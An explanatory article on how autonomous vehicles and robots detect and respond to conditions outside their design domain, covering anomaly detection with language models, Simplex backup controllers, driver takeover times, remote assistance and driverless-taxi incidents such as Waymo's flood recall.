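| Re-entering from outside | Conclusion held too briefly | The car has stopped at the water's edge. A lorry's wake uncovers the lane markings for a moment, and the car drives on | Whether the car waits until the road surface has stayed visible for a set time |

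Hawkins and colleagues note that tests can only sample a complex boundary, so developers may also need simulation and analysis.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

The twelve checks depend on the developers knowing which boundary to look for. Out-of-distribution detection is meant for inputs that differ from the training data in ways nobody specified. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

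Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, use scores of this kind. A neural network turns each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that observations with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores the embeddings of past observations from situations it handled safely. In the simplest version, the score for a new embedding *e* is:

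*s*(*e*) = −max cos(*e*, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ stands for each stored embedding in turn, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The formula therefore finds the most similar past observation. A score of −1 means a perfect match, and higher scores mean less familiar observations.

The researchers set the threshold by scoring each stored observation against all the others and picking a value that, say, 95% of the scores do not exceed. About 5% of ordinary observations will then cause false alarms. A system that makes ten checks a second would have a false alarm every two seconds on average, although the alarms would probably come in clusters because successive images are similar. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more unfamiliar events.

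The rarity of abnormal events makes this trade harder, as with the earlier trigger for deep water. At the same rates (one abnormal situation in 10,000, and a detector that is right 99% of the time on both kinds), a million situations would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are true. Catching the one missed event would hardly change that share. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

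### What conformal calibration guarantees

A threshold based on past observations gives only an estimate of the future false-alarm rate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that later work could use conformal prediction to obtain a guarantee.

Suppose a team collects 999 normal situations, separate from the training data, and scores how unusual each one is. It sets the alarm threshold at the 990th score, counting from the lowest. If the next normal situation comes from the same source as the first 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the top ten and causes a false alarm is therefore at most 1%. This holds for any scoring method, and the team doesn't need to know how the scores are distributed.

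The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that gives floods and dry roads similar scores can satisfy it and still miss nearly every flood. To guarantee a limit on missed events, the team would need a representative sample of abnormal situations, which it lacks for events nobody foresaw. Guaranteeing a very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. A useful guarantee of at most one false alarm in 10,000 situations needs at least 9,999 calibration situations, and thousands of frames from one journey do not count as thousands of separate situations.

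The calculation also assumes that the order of the situations makes no difference, so that the next one could just as well have been among the first 999. Statisticians call this exchangeability. It fails when conditions change. If the team calibrates the detector in summer, autumn leaves may push the scores of safe roads above the threshold. A new city or a replacement camera can do the same. The guarantee then no longer applies, and the only sign is a rise in alarms, which could equally mean that the roads have become more dangerous.

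### Familiar objects in a misleading arrangement

Some dangerous scenes contain nothing unfamiliar. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) mention Tesla cars whose driver-assistance system disengaged because of unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck, and others that braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. No single component failed in these cases. The truck was carrying real traffic lights, but they didn't control the road. The paper calls such cases semantic anomalies.

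*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) defines a semantic anomaly as a driving scene in which two objects have an unexpected relationship. A truck carrying a traffic light is an example, even though both objects are ordinary. Because the paper's formula compares objects in pairs, it could miss a scene in which every pair looks normal but a combination of three objects does not.

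A detector that measures unusual textures might respond to rippling brown water on a road but miss a smooth flood that reflects the sky. A person would recognise the flood from parked cars with water up to their doors. To do the same, a detector needs some knowledge of how objects normally relate to each other. Large language models have learned a good deal of this knowledge from text, but they can take many seconds to answer.

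### A fast check followed by slower reasoning

Sinha and colleagues address the delay with a two-stage method, AESOP. It first runs the embedding check described above on every observation. If the score passes the threshold, a larger language model receives a text description of the scene and decides whether the robot should continue or use one of several fallbacks. While the model runs, a planner keeps the robot on a path from which those fallbacks remain possible, usually by slowing it down.

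The researchers first tested the fast check on text descriptions of scenes for three imaginary robots: a warehouse arm (1,551 scenes), a driverless taxi (840) and an air taxi (18,400). They compared embeddings from nine language models. With enough varied past experience, the embedding check was more accurate than asking GPT-4 whether a scene was normal. Accuracy rose steadily as the record of past experience covered more kinds of object, but additional observations helped less and less. MPNet, a 110-million-parameter model trained specifically to produce embeddings, often beat a model three times its size.

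For the slower stage, the researchers gave language models unusual air-taxi scenes and asked whether each one called for a fallback. GPT-4, when it reasoned in writing before answering, flagged 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered directly, flagged 97% of the dangerous scenes but also 54% of the harmless ones.

They then used images from CARLA, a driving simulator, with scenes based on real failures such as the billboard stop signs. The results for the main methods were:

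| Method | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings, Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 95% | 5% |
| Text embeddings, MPNet (110 million) | 69% | 5% |
| Image embeddings, CLIP | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning in writing | 89% | 10% |
| GPT-4V, direct answer | 97% | 27% |
| GPT-4 on text, direct answer | 74% | 19% |
| SCOD, an older detector | 40% | 6% |

The two text-embedding results are probably optimistic, because the researchers gave these models correct lists of the objects in each scene. They did this because their object detector sometimes labelled ordinary stop signs in the simulator as "images of stop signs". On a real road, the embedding check depends on the object detector's output. If the detector labels a flood as "road", the check has no unusual text to detect.

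CLIP embeddings come straight from the image and avoid this problem, but they can raise many false alarms on unfamiliar routes. In the main test, the stored experience included the routes on which the anomalies later appeared. When the researchers built the record only from other routes, CLIP's false alarms rose from 5% to 57%, because it flagged small visual differences on an unfamiliar street as anomalies. Its threshold was not conformal, but it relied on the same assumption that new normal scenes resemble the old ones.

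There was also a trade-off between speed and accuracy. On a small onboard computer, the object detector took 0.025 seconds on average, MPNet 0.028 and Mistral 0.32. Queries to remote models took 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds for GPT-4, both with written reasoning. MPNet, the fastest embedding model, missed 31% of the driving anomalies. The slow stage cannot correct those misses because it runs only after an alarm. A car moving at 20 metres per second would travel about 380 metres during a GPT-4 query of that length.

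The planner can manage such waits if it allows for them. In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always reached the landing area that the language model chose, whereas a planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights. However, the simulation assumed that answers took at most 1.5 seconds, which is less than the average response time the researchers measured for either remote model.

They also flew a real drone, allowing for measured delays, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the slow stage. A keyboard lying on the ground triggered the fast check, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned. When a second drone was already on the landing spot, the model sent the first one elsewhere. These flights show that the two stages can work together on real hardware, but they were too few to establish how often the stages would fail.

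Even with both stages, most alarms can be false when dangerous situations are rare. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, the fast check performs as Mistral did in the simulator, and the slow stage performs as GPT-4 did on the air-taxi scenes. If their errors were independent, about 59 false alarms would pass both stages for every true one. The fast check alone would produce more than 500 false alarms for every true one.

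### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems are faster, and researchers have tried some on real images. Brusnicki and colleagues asked 32 vision-language models, which take both images and text, whether traffic scenes were anomalous. The models recognised between 16% and 82% of the anomalies. The researchers then had models describe the scene in four layers (street, infrastructure, movable objects and environment) before deciding. This raised the share that Gemini 2.0 Flash recognised from 62% to 90%.

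They also used this method to label images and trained a smaller open model on the results. On 1,020 real images, half of them anomalous, the model recognised 90.8% of the anomalies and classified 93.8% of all images correctly, taking 0.08 seconds per image. Those figures imply false alarms on about 3% of normal images, so false alarms would still far outnumber true ones if only one image in 10,000 were anomalous. Subtle changes in light and weather, such as fog, remained the hardest anomalies to recognise.

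The training and test images came from the same collection, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system detects kinds of anomaly that the collection lacks. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, found that testing on familiar kinds of anomaly can make a detector look much better than it is. A model with extra training was 93.6% accurate when the training and test videos included variants of the same scenarios. When they kept whole groups of scenarios out of the training, accuracy fell to about 73%, below the 82% of a comparable version with no extra training.

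Adejumo and colleagues' monitor checks whether the car's response suits the scene, rather than whether the scene is unusual. A vision-language model uses 2.5 seconds of video to predict whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait, and the monitor compares this prediction with the car's actual motion. This approach is relevant to Waymo's 2026 flood recall, where a detector that only reports unusual scenes would have added little because the software had already detected the water but let the car drive on.

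On 235 computer-generated videos, the monitor was right 83.0% of the time, against 74.5% for a model that judged the video in one step. It detected 77% of the inappropriate responses, against 54% for the one-step model, but its false alarm rate was higher, at 12% against 7%. In a closely related version, the researchers marked the decision time in each video by hand. That version detected 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a stop sign on a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Driving into a flood is a failure of the second kind. The monitor's rules also treat "continue" and "slow" as compatible, so it would not flag a car that kept its speed when it should have slowed for water.

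This version took a median of 46.9 seconds per video, so for now the method is better suited to reviewing a journey afterwards than to making decisions during it. It has not been tested on real footage.

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, cut a vision-language model's response time from about 25 seconds to about 0.5, partly by storing its internal numbers with four bits each. They consider this fast enough for a monitor that runs once or twice a second beside the main driving software, because such anomalies usually develop over seconds. It could still be too slow on the flooded road, where the car had only 0.7 seconds to spare. If the water comes into view just after a check has begun, the next check may start up to a second later.

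The type of compression mattered a great deal. With another four-bit format, NF4, the model recognised only 10.6% of anomalies in video. The same format was competitive on still images, so testing on still images alone would not have revealed the failure.

Runwal and colleagues also report that a conventional detector separated photographs of damaged and undamaged roads almost perfectly. They conclude that it had learned to tell the two sets of photographs apart rather than to recognise damage, because the sets came from different cameras and places.

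### Why no detector works for every kind of novelty

Better models will probably improve these figures, but one limit will remain however good the model is. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies detectors that learn only from normal data. It calls detection learnable if some method gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable performance as the training data grow, whichever permitted kind of novelty then appears.

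Reliably telling novel inputs from normal ones has been proved impossible in general when the two can overlap. For example, if shallow water over sound asphalt and shallow water over a hole in a washed-out road produce the same camera image, a detector that uses only the image must treat them alike. It will be wrong about one of them, however much data its developers collect.

Detection can also be impossible even when normal and novel inputs never overlap. The training data include only some examples of what is normal, so they don't establish where normality ends. An image between two known examples could be another harmless wet road or something new, and the data may fit both possibilities. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reaches a similar negative result even under a weaker definition of learning, in which the amount of data needed may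 vary from case to case. It also extends the "no free lunch" theorem to novelty detection. That theorem, a classic result in learning theory, rules out a single learning method that succeeds at every task.

The 2025 analysis also gives a working method for cases in which novel inputs lie at least a fixed distance from all normal ones. Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the normal ones in both content and style. They recommend designing different algorithms for different situations rather than expecting one to work everywhere.

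A design team therefore needs to state what each detector is for. The team can test the claim that a detector "detects standing water deeper than 10 centimetres at 80 metres in daylight", but nobody can support the general claim that it "detects unexpected events". Several detectors that use different information will cover more kinds of novelty than one, but each adds false alarms. This is another reason for an alarm to trigger a mild response at first, such as easing off the accelerator.

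Teams can also change what the system measures, because whether normal and novel inputs overlap depends partly on the sensors. A flood and a wet road may look the same in a camera image. But if the car has a detailed map of road heights and its lidar gets a usable return from the water, it could detect that the surface ahead is 40 centimetres higher than it should be. The car can then compare a height with a limit instead of recognising a subtle difference in appearance. The washed-out road under a shallow puddle would still appear normal in both the camera and lidar data.

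## What should a system do when conditions are outside its design?

A car that detects deep water ahead still has to respond, and every option can be dangerous in the wrong place. SACE addresses this in Activity 24, which covers how a system crosses the boundary of its operating domain, and Activity 25, which covers how it keeps the risk low outside that domain.

### Crossing the boundary

Hawkins and colleagues describe a system by whether it is inside its operating domain and whether it is operating autonomously. For the flooded road, the four states might be:

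| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous** | State 1: the car drives itself on a wet road | State 2: the car drives itself into the flood |
| **Not autonomous** | State 3: a person drives on a wet road | State 4: a person drives into the flood |

A system can move from each of the four states to any other, which makes twelve transitions. A car that can drive itself only on motorways moves from state 1 to state 2 if it follows a diversion onto a minor road after an accident. This transition raises the risk, and developers should expect the system to leave state 2 again before long. Two other transitions should never happen, because in both a system under a person's control starts to operate by itself outside its domain. Hawkins and colleagues treat these as errors in detection or processing.

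Moves from state 1 to states 3 and 4 are safe only if a person takes control successfully and in time. The SACE table doesn't repeat this requirement for moves from state 2, which it lists as safe because they end autonomous operation outside the domain. But a person who takes over in state 2 does so in conditions that the car could not handle, so developers should apply the same requirement there.

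The right moment for a handover also depends on the surroundings. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a ship that can navigate by itself only where the channel is wide enough. The ship may be unable to cope if it keeps control in a narrow channel, and the crew may not be ready if it hands over in a wide one. On a seaway of varying width it might hand over repeatedly, so a route with wider channels could be safer even if it is longer.

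The model has no separate state for a vehicle that has stopped with neither the system nor a person in control, such as a driverless taxi in a flooded lane. The model's developers could add one, since the passengers may need help and the traffic behind is still moving.

### What each fallback needs

In Activity 25, developers define a minimum risk strategy, which determines how the system responds when it leaves its domain. The safest response is often to return to the domain, as when a submersible that has sunk below its permitted depth rises again. But a car cannot change extreme weather, so it needs another way to reduce the risk.

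A satellite that loses contact with the ground can enter a "safe mode", in which it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at Earth and listens for commands. Hawkins and colleagues suggest similar modes for underwater robots, but point out that such a robot must not endanger other vessels while it protects itself. A road vehicle also has to protect its occupants and the people around it.

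The table compares the main options:

| Fallback | What it needs in order to be safe | What could go wrong at the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the domain | A safe route back | The turning is closed, or the other road is flooded too |
| Slow down | Enough grip, and traffic behind that can react | The car still enters the water |
| Stop in place | Enough distance, and a spot where it is safe to stand | Another vehicle hits the car from behind, or the water rises |
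| Pull over | A clear path to firm ground beside the lane | Water hides a ditch |
| Hand over to a person | Someone able to drive, with time to understand the situation | The car reaches the water first |
| Ask remotely | A working connection, a free assistant and a safe way to wait | The storm cuts the connection, or many cars ask at once |
| Enter a protective mode | Functions that keep everyone safe until help arrives | The lights and doors work, but the car blocks an escape route |

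Slowing down is often a good first step because it gives the car more time to use other options, such as finding the turning or reaching an assistant. Handing over control and asking for remote help both depend on another fallback, since the car needs something safe to do until a person responds. McDermid and colleagues require a system to preserve safety outside its domain where handing control back to a person would be impracticable or unethical. A taxi whose only passenger is a child would be one such case.

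### When must the backup take control?

A safe fallback is of little use if the system starts it too late. The Simplex architecture addresses this with a decision module that chooses between two controllers. A controller that may be too complex to verify fully normally runs the system, and a simpler backup is ready to replace it. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

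The decision module relies on the distinction between admissible and recoverable states in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). A state is admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints and operating limits. It is recoverable if the backup can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A car travelling at 40 mph one metre from the water is in an admissible state, because it is still on dry road, but not in a recoverable one.

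The complex controller may therefore stay in charge only while every state that the system could reach before the next check is recoverable. If *x* is the current state, *Δ* the time between checks and *R* the set of recoverable states, the condition is:

Reach(*x*, *Δ*) ⊆ *R*

If the condition fails, the backup has to take over immediately, because by the next check it may be too late.

As an illustration, suppose the backup simply brakes to a stop in the lane, and the brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the switch. At speed *v*, with response time *t* and braking *b*, the car needs *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*b*. At 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), this gives:

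| Braking | Distance during response | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 9 m | 40 m | 49 m |
| 2.5 m/s² | 9 m | 64 m | 73 m |

The braking rates are assumptions, not measurements of any car on standing water.

The decision module has to switch at a slightly greater distance than these totals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the complex controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² between checks, the car could be nearly two metres closer to the water and moving a little faster at the next check. With braking at 4 m/s², the backup would then have to take over about 52 metres from the water instead of 49.

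Engineers can apply the rule in several ways. They can shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin based on how much the state can change in one time step, and switch to the backup when the system leaves the smaller set. They can predict the next state from the complex controller's proposed action, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). Or they can compute the reachable states while the car is moving. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, the backup takes over if the area the car could reach overlaps with an obstacle or with the area another vehicle could reach.

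The system also needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller, because switching back and forth quickly can make a system unstable even if both controllers work well separately. The path-tracking design therefore makes the complex controller wait until the backup has had time to stabilise the system.

### The backup has to work in the same conditions

Like the following-distance rule, the calculation above goes wrong if the assumed braking rate is wrong. Suppose the software assumes braking at 4 m/s² but the wet road allows only 2.5. The decision module lets the car continue until it is 49 metres from the water, and the backup then brakes as designed, but the car still enters the water at about 11 metres per second, or 25 mph.

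Developers can use the lower braking rate whenever the road might be slippery, but then the car has to detect the water from at least 73 metres. If it can detect water only from 49 metres, it has to drive no faster than about 14.4 metres per second (32 mph) to stop in time at 2.5 m/s². Slowing by 8 mph before any water is in view therefore makes up for the weaker braking, provided the car recognises that the road may be slippery.

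The same difficulty appears in research on how to switch between controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the switching logic is limited by how well engineers can characterise the states from which the backup controller can recover. Engineers can work out simple conditions in advance, which makes the checks fast, or have the system do more of the work as it runs. Some designs verify each proposed sequence of commands during operation and use a stored safe sequence if that takes too long. The stored sequence also has to suit the conditions, since braking in a straight line, for example, may be safe on wet asphalt but not on a muddy bend.

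The backup also has to start from a situation it can recover from. If a flash flood comes into view only 40 metres ahead, the car in the illustration cannot stop in time, even with the better brakes. The guarantee no longer applies, but braking at once would still cut the car's speed at the water from 40 mph to about 19. If water surrounds the car before the car detects it, stopping may be worse than driving slowly back out the way it came.

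Shared parts can cause both controllers to fail together. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the safety guarantee holds only if the backup and the decision module both run correctly in every control cycle. In the original Simplex design, a fault in the operating system could crash either of them. Similarly, if both controllers use the same perception software and it labels the flood on the road "wet asphalt", nothing prompts the decision module to switch to the backup.

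*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought on how much engineers have to verify. One places heavy demands on the backup, the monitor and the decision logic, so that regulators can certify a system whose main controller does not meet current standards. The other does not assume that the backup is safe or verified. The first approach suits a fixed manoeuvre, such as the predefined roll and pull that Auto GCAS uses to steer aircraft away from the ground automatically. A single manoeuvre that works everywhere is harder to find for road vehicles, because a stop that is safe in a car park may not be safe in a tunnel or on a level crossing.

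### Handing over to a person

A human driver may be able to handle a situation that the car cannot, but has to understand it first. Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers have taken around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over from automation. The figure comes from *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), a University of Leeds simulator study that reported results for 37 experienced drivers.

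Drivers travelled along a simulated motorway while the car controlled its own speed and steering. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off if the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. Drivers made few steering corrections in the first ten seconds after the automation switched off, then many, and their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds. They steered more steadily when they could predict the handover. This is discouraging for unforeseen events such as an unexpected flood, because drivers cannot predict those handovers.

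Most studies measure a shorter interval, the time until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 of these studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives the average and range of these results. Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports on work by Eriksson and Stanton, who observed 26 drivers in a simulator when nothing urgent was happening.

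The table adds how far a car would travel in each time at 40 mph:

| Measure | Time | Distance at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first action, across studies | 2.72 s | 49 m |
| Range of study averages for first action | 0.69 to 19.79 s | 12 to 354 m |
| Time to take control without urgency, individual drivers | 1.9 to 25.7 s | 34 to 460 m |
| Time for steering to stabilise | 35 to 40 s | 627 to 716 m |

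If the car signalled for help 49 metres from the water, the last point at which good brakes could still stop it in time, an average driver would not react until the car reached the water.

Drivers may be able to react faster than some of the long times suggest. In the study with the longest average, drivers had a 60-second countdown, and many may have taken their time. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration. They were slower when holding a device or doing something that required them to look away. Age had no consistent effect.

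According to Liang and colleagues, drivers given little time to take over can respond quickly but drive worse, because they overreact. But drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues reviewed experiments that suggest allowing 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the situation. They favour a time limit that adapts to the driver and the road, and that adds a margin to the predicted takeover time.

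An average is a poor basis for that limit because some drivers take much longer than most. If a car waits only as long as the average driver needs and has no other fallback, slower drivers won't have enough time. Eriksson and Stanton likewise advise designers to consider the whole range of drivers' times.

More time does not solve every handover problem. Hawkins and colleagues point out that people are bad at monitoring a machine for long periods and lose skill when they rarely drive. Handovers also tend to happen in difficult situations, which demand more skill than usual. A driver who does not understand why the car is turning off the road before the dip might override it and steer back towards the water. If it is unclear who has control, the driver and the car may each wait for the other to brake.

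### What regulations require

Under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, the car first asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or its driving system has a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, the car must switch on its hazard lights and slow to a standstill, normally aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

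At 40 mph, a car that kept its speed for those ten seconds would travel 179 metres and then need another 40 to stop, so it would not stop in time for a flood 80 metres ahead. While it waits for the driver, the car may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it, for instance because something blocks its path. Separate rules for emergency manoeuvres apply when a collision is imminent. For a nearby flood, the car would therefore have to treat the water as an obstacle instead of waiting for the manoeuvre to begin.

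The regulation's sequence also relies on someone being available in the driver's seat. A driverless taxi has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, and stopping in a flooded lane may not achieve that.

### Asking for help from a distance

A company that operates driverless cars can employ remote assistants to respond to requests from the cars. A car might send an image of the water so that an assistant can tell it whether to take the turning. The car still carries out the manoeuvre itself, unlike in remote driving, where a person steers it from a distance.

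The number of assistants needed depends on how often the cars ask for help and how long each request takes. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask once an hour and each request takes one minute. That makes 1,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 17 people busy. If a storm raises the rate to 20 requests per car per hour, the work would keep about 333 people busy.

These figures don't allow for requests that arrive together. Under a standard queueing model, in which requests arrive at random and vary in length but average one minute, 17 assistants would leave each car waiting nearly three minutes on average. With 22 assistants, the average wait would fall to about two seconds. But in the storm about 333 requests arrived each minute, and 22 assistants could answer only about 22 of them, so the queue would at first grow by about 311 cars a minute.

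A company could train extra staff for storms, but it would have to get them to their desks before the flooding starts. It could also reduce the number of questions from cars by closing a road to the whole fleet once one assistant confirms that it has flooded. The cars still need a fallback that works without an answer, since the storm may also disrupt the mobile network.

### Planning a fallback for an unfamiliar scene

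For most of the fallbacks above, designers choose the possible responses in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a method that lets a robot choose a place to go and plan a path there when something unexpected happens. Engineers still supply general strategies, such as "vacant road shoulders" for a car or "empty flat roofs" for a drone.

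FORTRESS does the slow work while nothing is wrong:

1. A vision-language model examines a camera image and marks places that fit a strategy. The robot uses depth data to work out where they are.
2. A large AI model lists general dangers in the surroundings, such as "near human" or "high temperature".
3. The system turns descriptions of safe past scenes into embeddings and measures how close each one is to each danger. It uses these distances to set a threshold for every danger.

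When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot checks nearby areas against the thresholds and plans a path to one of the stored places. The path must avoid any area whose description is too close to a danger. If no path is safe, the robot tries another place or strategy. The method can distinguish between combinations of objects, so a ladder may be acceptable while a person standing on one is not.

This preparation makes the response fast. On a real drone's computer, finding possible landing places took 5.8 seconds on average, and listing the dangers took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, checking for danger took 0.011 seconds and planning a path took 1.28 seconds. A car at 40 mph would travel about 23 metres in 1.28 seconds, so it would still need to slow down while planning.

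Ganai and colleagues first tested how well the method separates safe from unsafe descriptions. They compared it with reasoning models that judged each description on the spot. The scores below are averages of the share of unsafe descriptions detected and the share of safe ones accepted:

| Test | FORTRESS, best of three embedding models shown | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary boats | 97% | 83% |
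| Imaginary driverless cars | 90% | 86% |
| Real four-legged robot in a room under construction | 90% | 87% |

The advantage was small on the real robot, and it depended on the embedding model. A different embedding model did best in each test, and the one that scored 90% for driverless cars scored only 66% on the robot. The best FORTRESS version detected 82% of the unsafe descriptions on the robot, while the reasoning model o4-mini detected all of them. But o4-mini also rejected 30% of the safe descriptions, compared with 2% for FORTRESS. Missing a danger may lead the robot to hurt someone, and rejecting too many safe places may leave it with nowhere to go.

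The researchers then had a simulated drone look for a roof to land on in a city where some roofs held people, vehicles or fire engines. FORTRESS found and followed a safe plan more than 90% of the time. It failed when every roof had something unsafe on it. The researchers compared it with two earlier methods, to which they added their own way of finding landing places. The one based on AESOP, the two-stage method described earlier, planned paths close to dangers such as a fire engine or a rooftop party. The one based on Safe-Lang kept four metres away from every object it detected and often found no path. The researchers also flew a real drone, which shows that the parts can work together but not how often they would fail.

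*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, discusses FORTRESS alongside AESOP. It also describes a design by Musau and colleagues that wraps a learned controller in switching logic and a safety controller, much as Simplex does. The two approaches could be combined, with a planner like FORTRESS finding a possible place to stop and a Simplex rule determining how long the car can wait before it has to start braking.

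FORTRESS is not yet suited to the flooded road. It keeps a fixed distance from each danger and does not handle changes in surface grip, wind, or moving goals such as a gap in traffic, which Ganai and colleagues leave to future work. A car might correctly pick a dry lay-by beyond the turning and plan a path that avoids the water, then slide past the turning because the plan was based on normal grip.

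## What happened when driverless taxis met unplanned conditions?

Driverless taxis have met power cuts, floods and closed roads while carrying passengers, and companies and regulators have published accounts of some of these events. Most of the recent accounts concern Waymo, which provides over half a million trips a week, according to its spokesperson in FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Waymo owns its cars, so it carries out a recall by changing their software or limiting where they may drive. It reports each recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

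### A pull-over that injured a pedestrian

An earlier case involved Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that belonged to General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

In its recall filing the next month, Cruise explained that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a light side impact, but with a person under the car, the safe response was to stay still. The perception error led to a serious injury because the software used a fallback suited to the wrong type of crash.

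Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a similar crash. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the taxi business, so the new software got little testing on the road.

### Waiting for an answer at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before it proceeds. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares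 Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars had recognised the dark signals and had a suitable rule for them, but the confirmation step failed. Waymo had introduced this step as a precaution early in its deployment and believes it worked in smaller outages. The check delays one car only briefly, but requests from a whole fleet can overwhelm the assistants, as in the earlier storm calculation.

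The stopped cars also got in one another's way. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, someone may have to move one car before another can leave. That is difficult if the cars and their remote assistants treat each vehicle as independent.

Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began giving the fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars would cross dark junctions more decisively. Whether this works won't be known until another large outage. The change also means that human assistants check fewer of the cars' decisions at dark junctions. Waymo's account doesn't include how often an assistant had overruled a car, so outsiders cannot judge how much safety these checks were adding.

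California has since added a measure for whole fleets. According to Sierra Daily News, local emergency officials can temporarily close an area to driverless vehicles. Those already inside must leave, though a car stuck waiting for an answer may be unable to.

### Slowing for a flood without stopping

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed." The water swept it into Salado Creek, according to KSAT's *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (2026).

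Waymo reported that, on faster roads, its cars "may slow but not stop" for a potentially impassable flooded lane. Perception had worked at least well enough for the car to slow, but the car should have stopped. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank, and different causes would need different repairs. The car may have underestimated the depth, given too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road, or had no rule that required a stop.

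Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the flood, it had already used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from more of the times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. In SACE terms, this made the operating domain smaller. The filing, which Waymo submitted in May while still developing the final remedy, does not describe any change to what a car does when it detects deep water.

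Restrictions of this kind work only if the company knows about a flood in time. A month later, on 20 May, it did not. The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that a sudden storm flooded Atlanta's streets before a flash flood advisory went out. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the paper, was in a Waymo that got stuck three times:

| Where | What happened, by Knudsen's account | How the car got out |
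|---|---|---|
| Church car park | The car tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded car park | A customer service agent reversed it |
| Near Morehouse College | It drove into a flooded road at normal speed | It moved off by itself after 5 to 10 minutes |
| Under a bridge | It took the lane with more water, while cars in the other lane passed more easily | An agent reversed it |

The first of these resembles the Cruise crash, because the fallback led to the problem. The second looks like a failure to recognise the water, although confirming that would require the car's log. Waymo's statement in Quartz (2026) describes a different, unoccupied car that "encountered a flooded road and stopped."

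Waymo didn't answer AJC's question about how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main. A weather alert wouldn't warn of such a flood, so the car would depend on its own sensors and rules.

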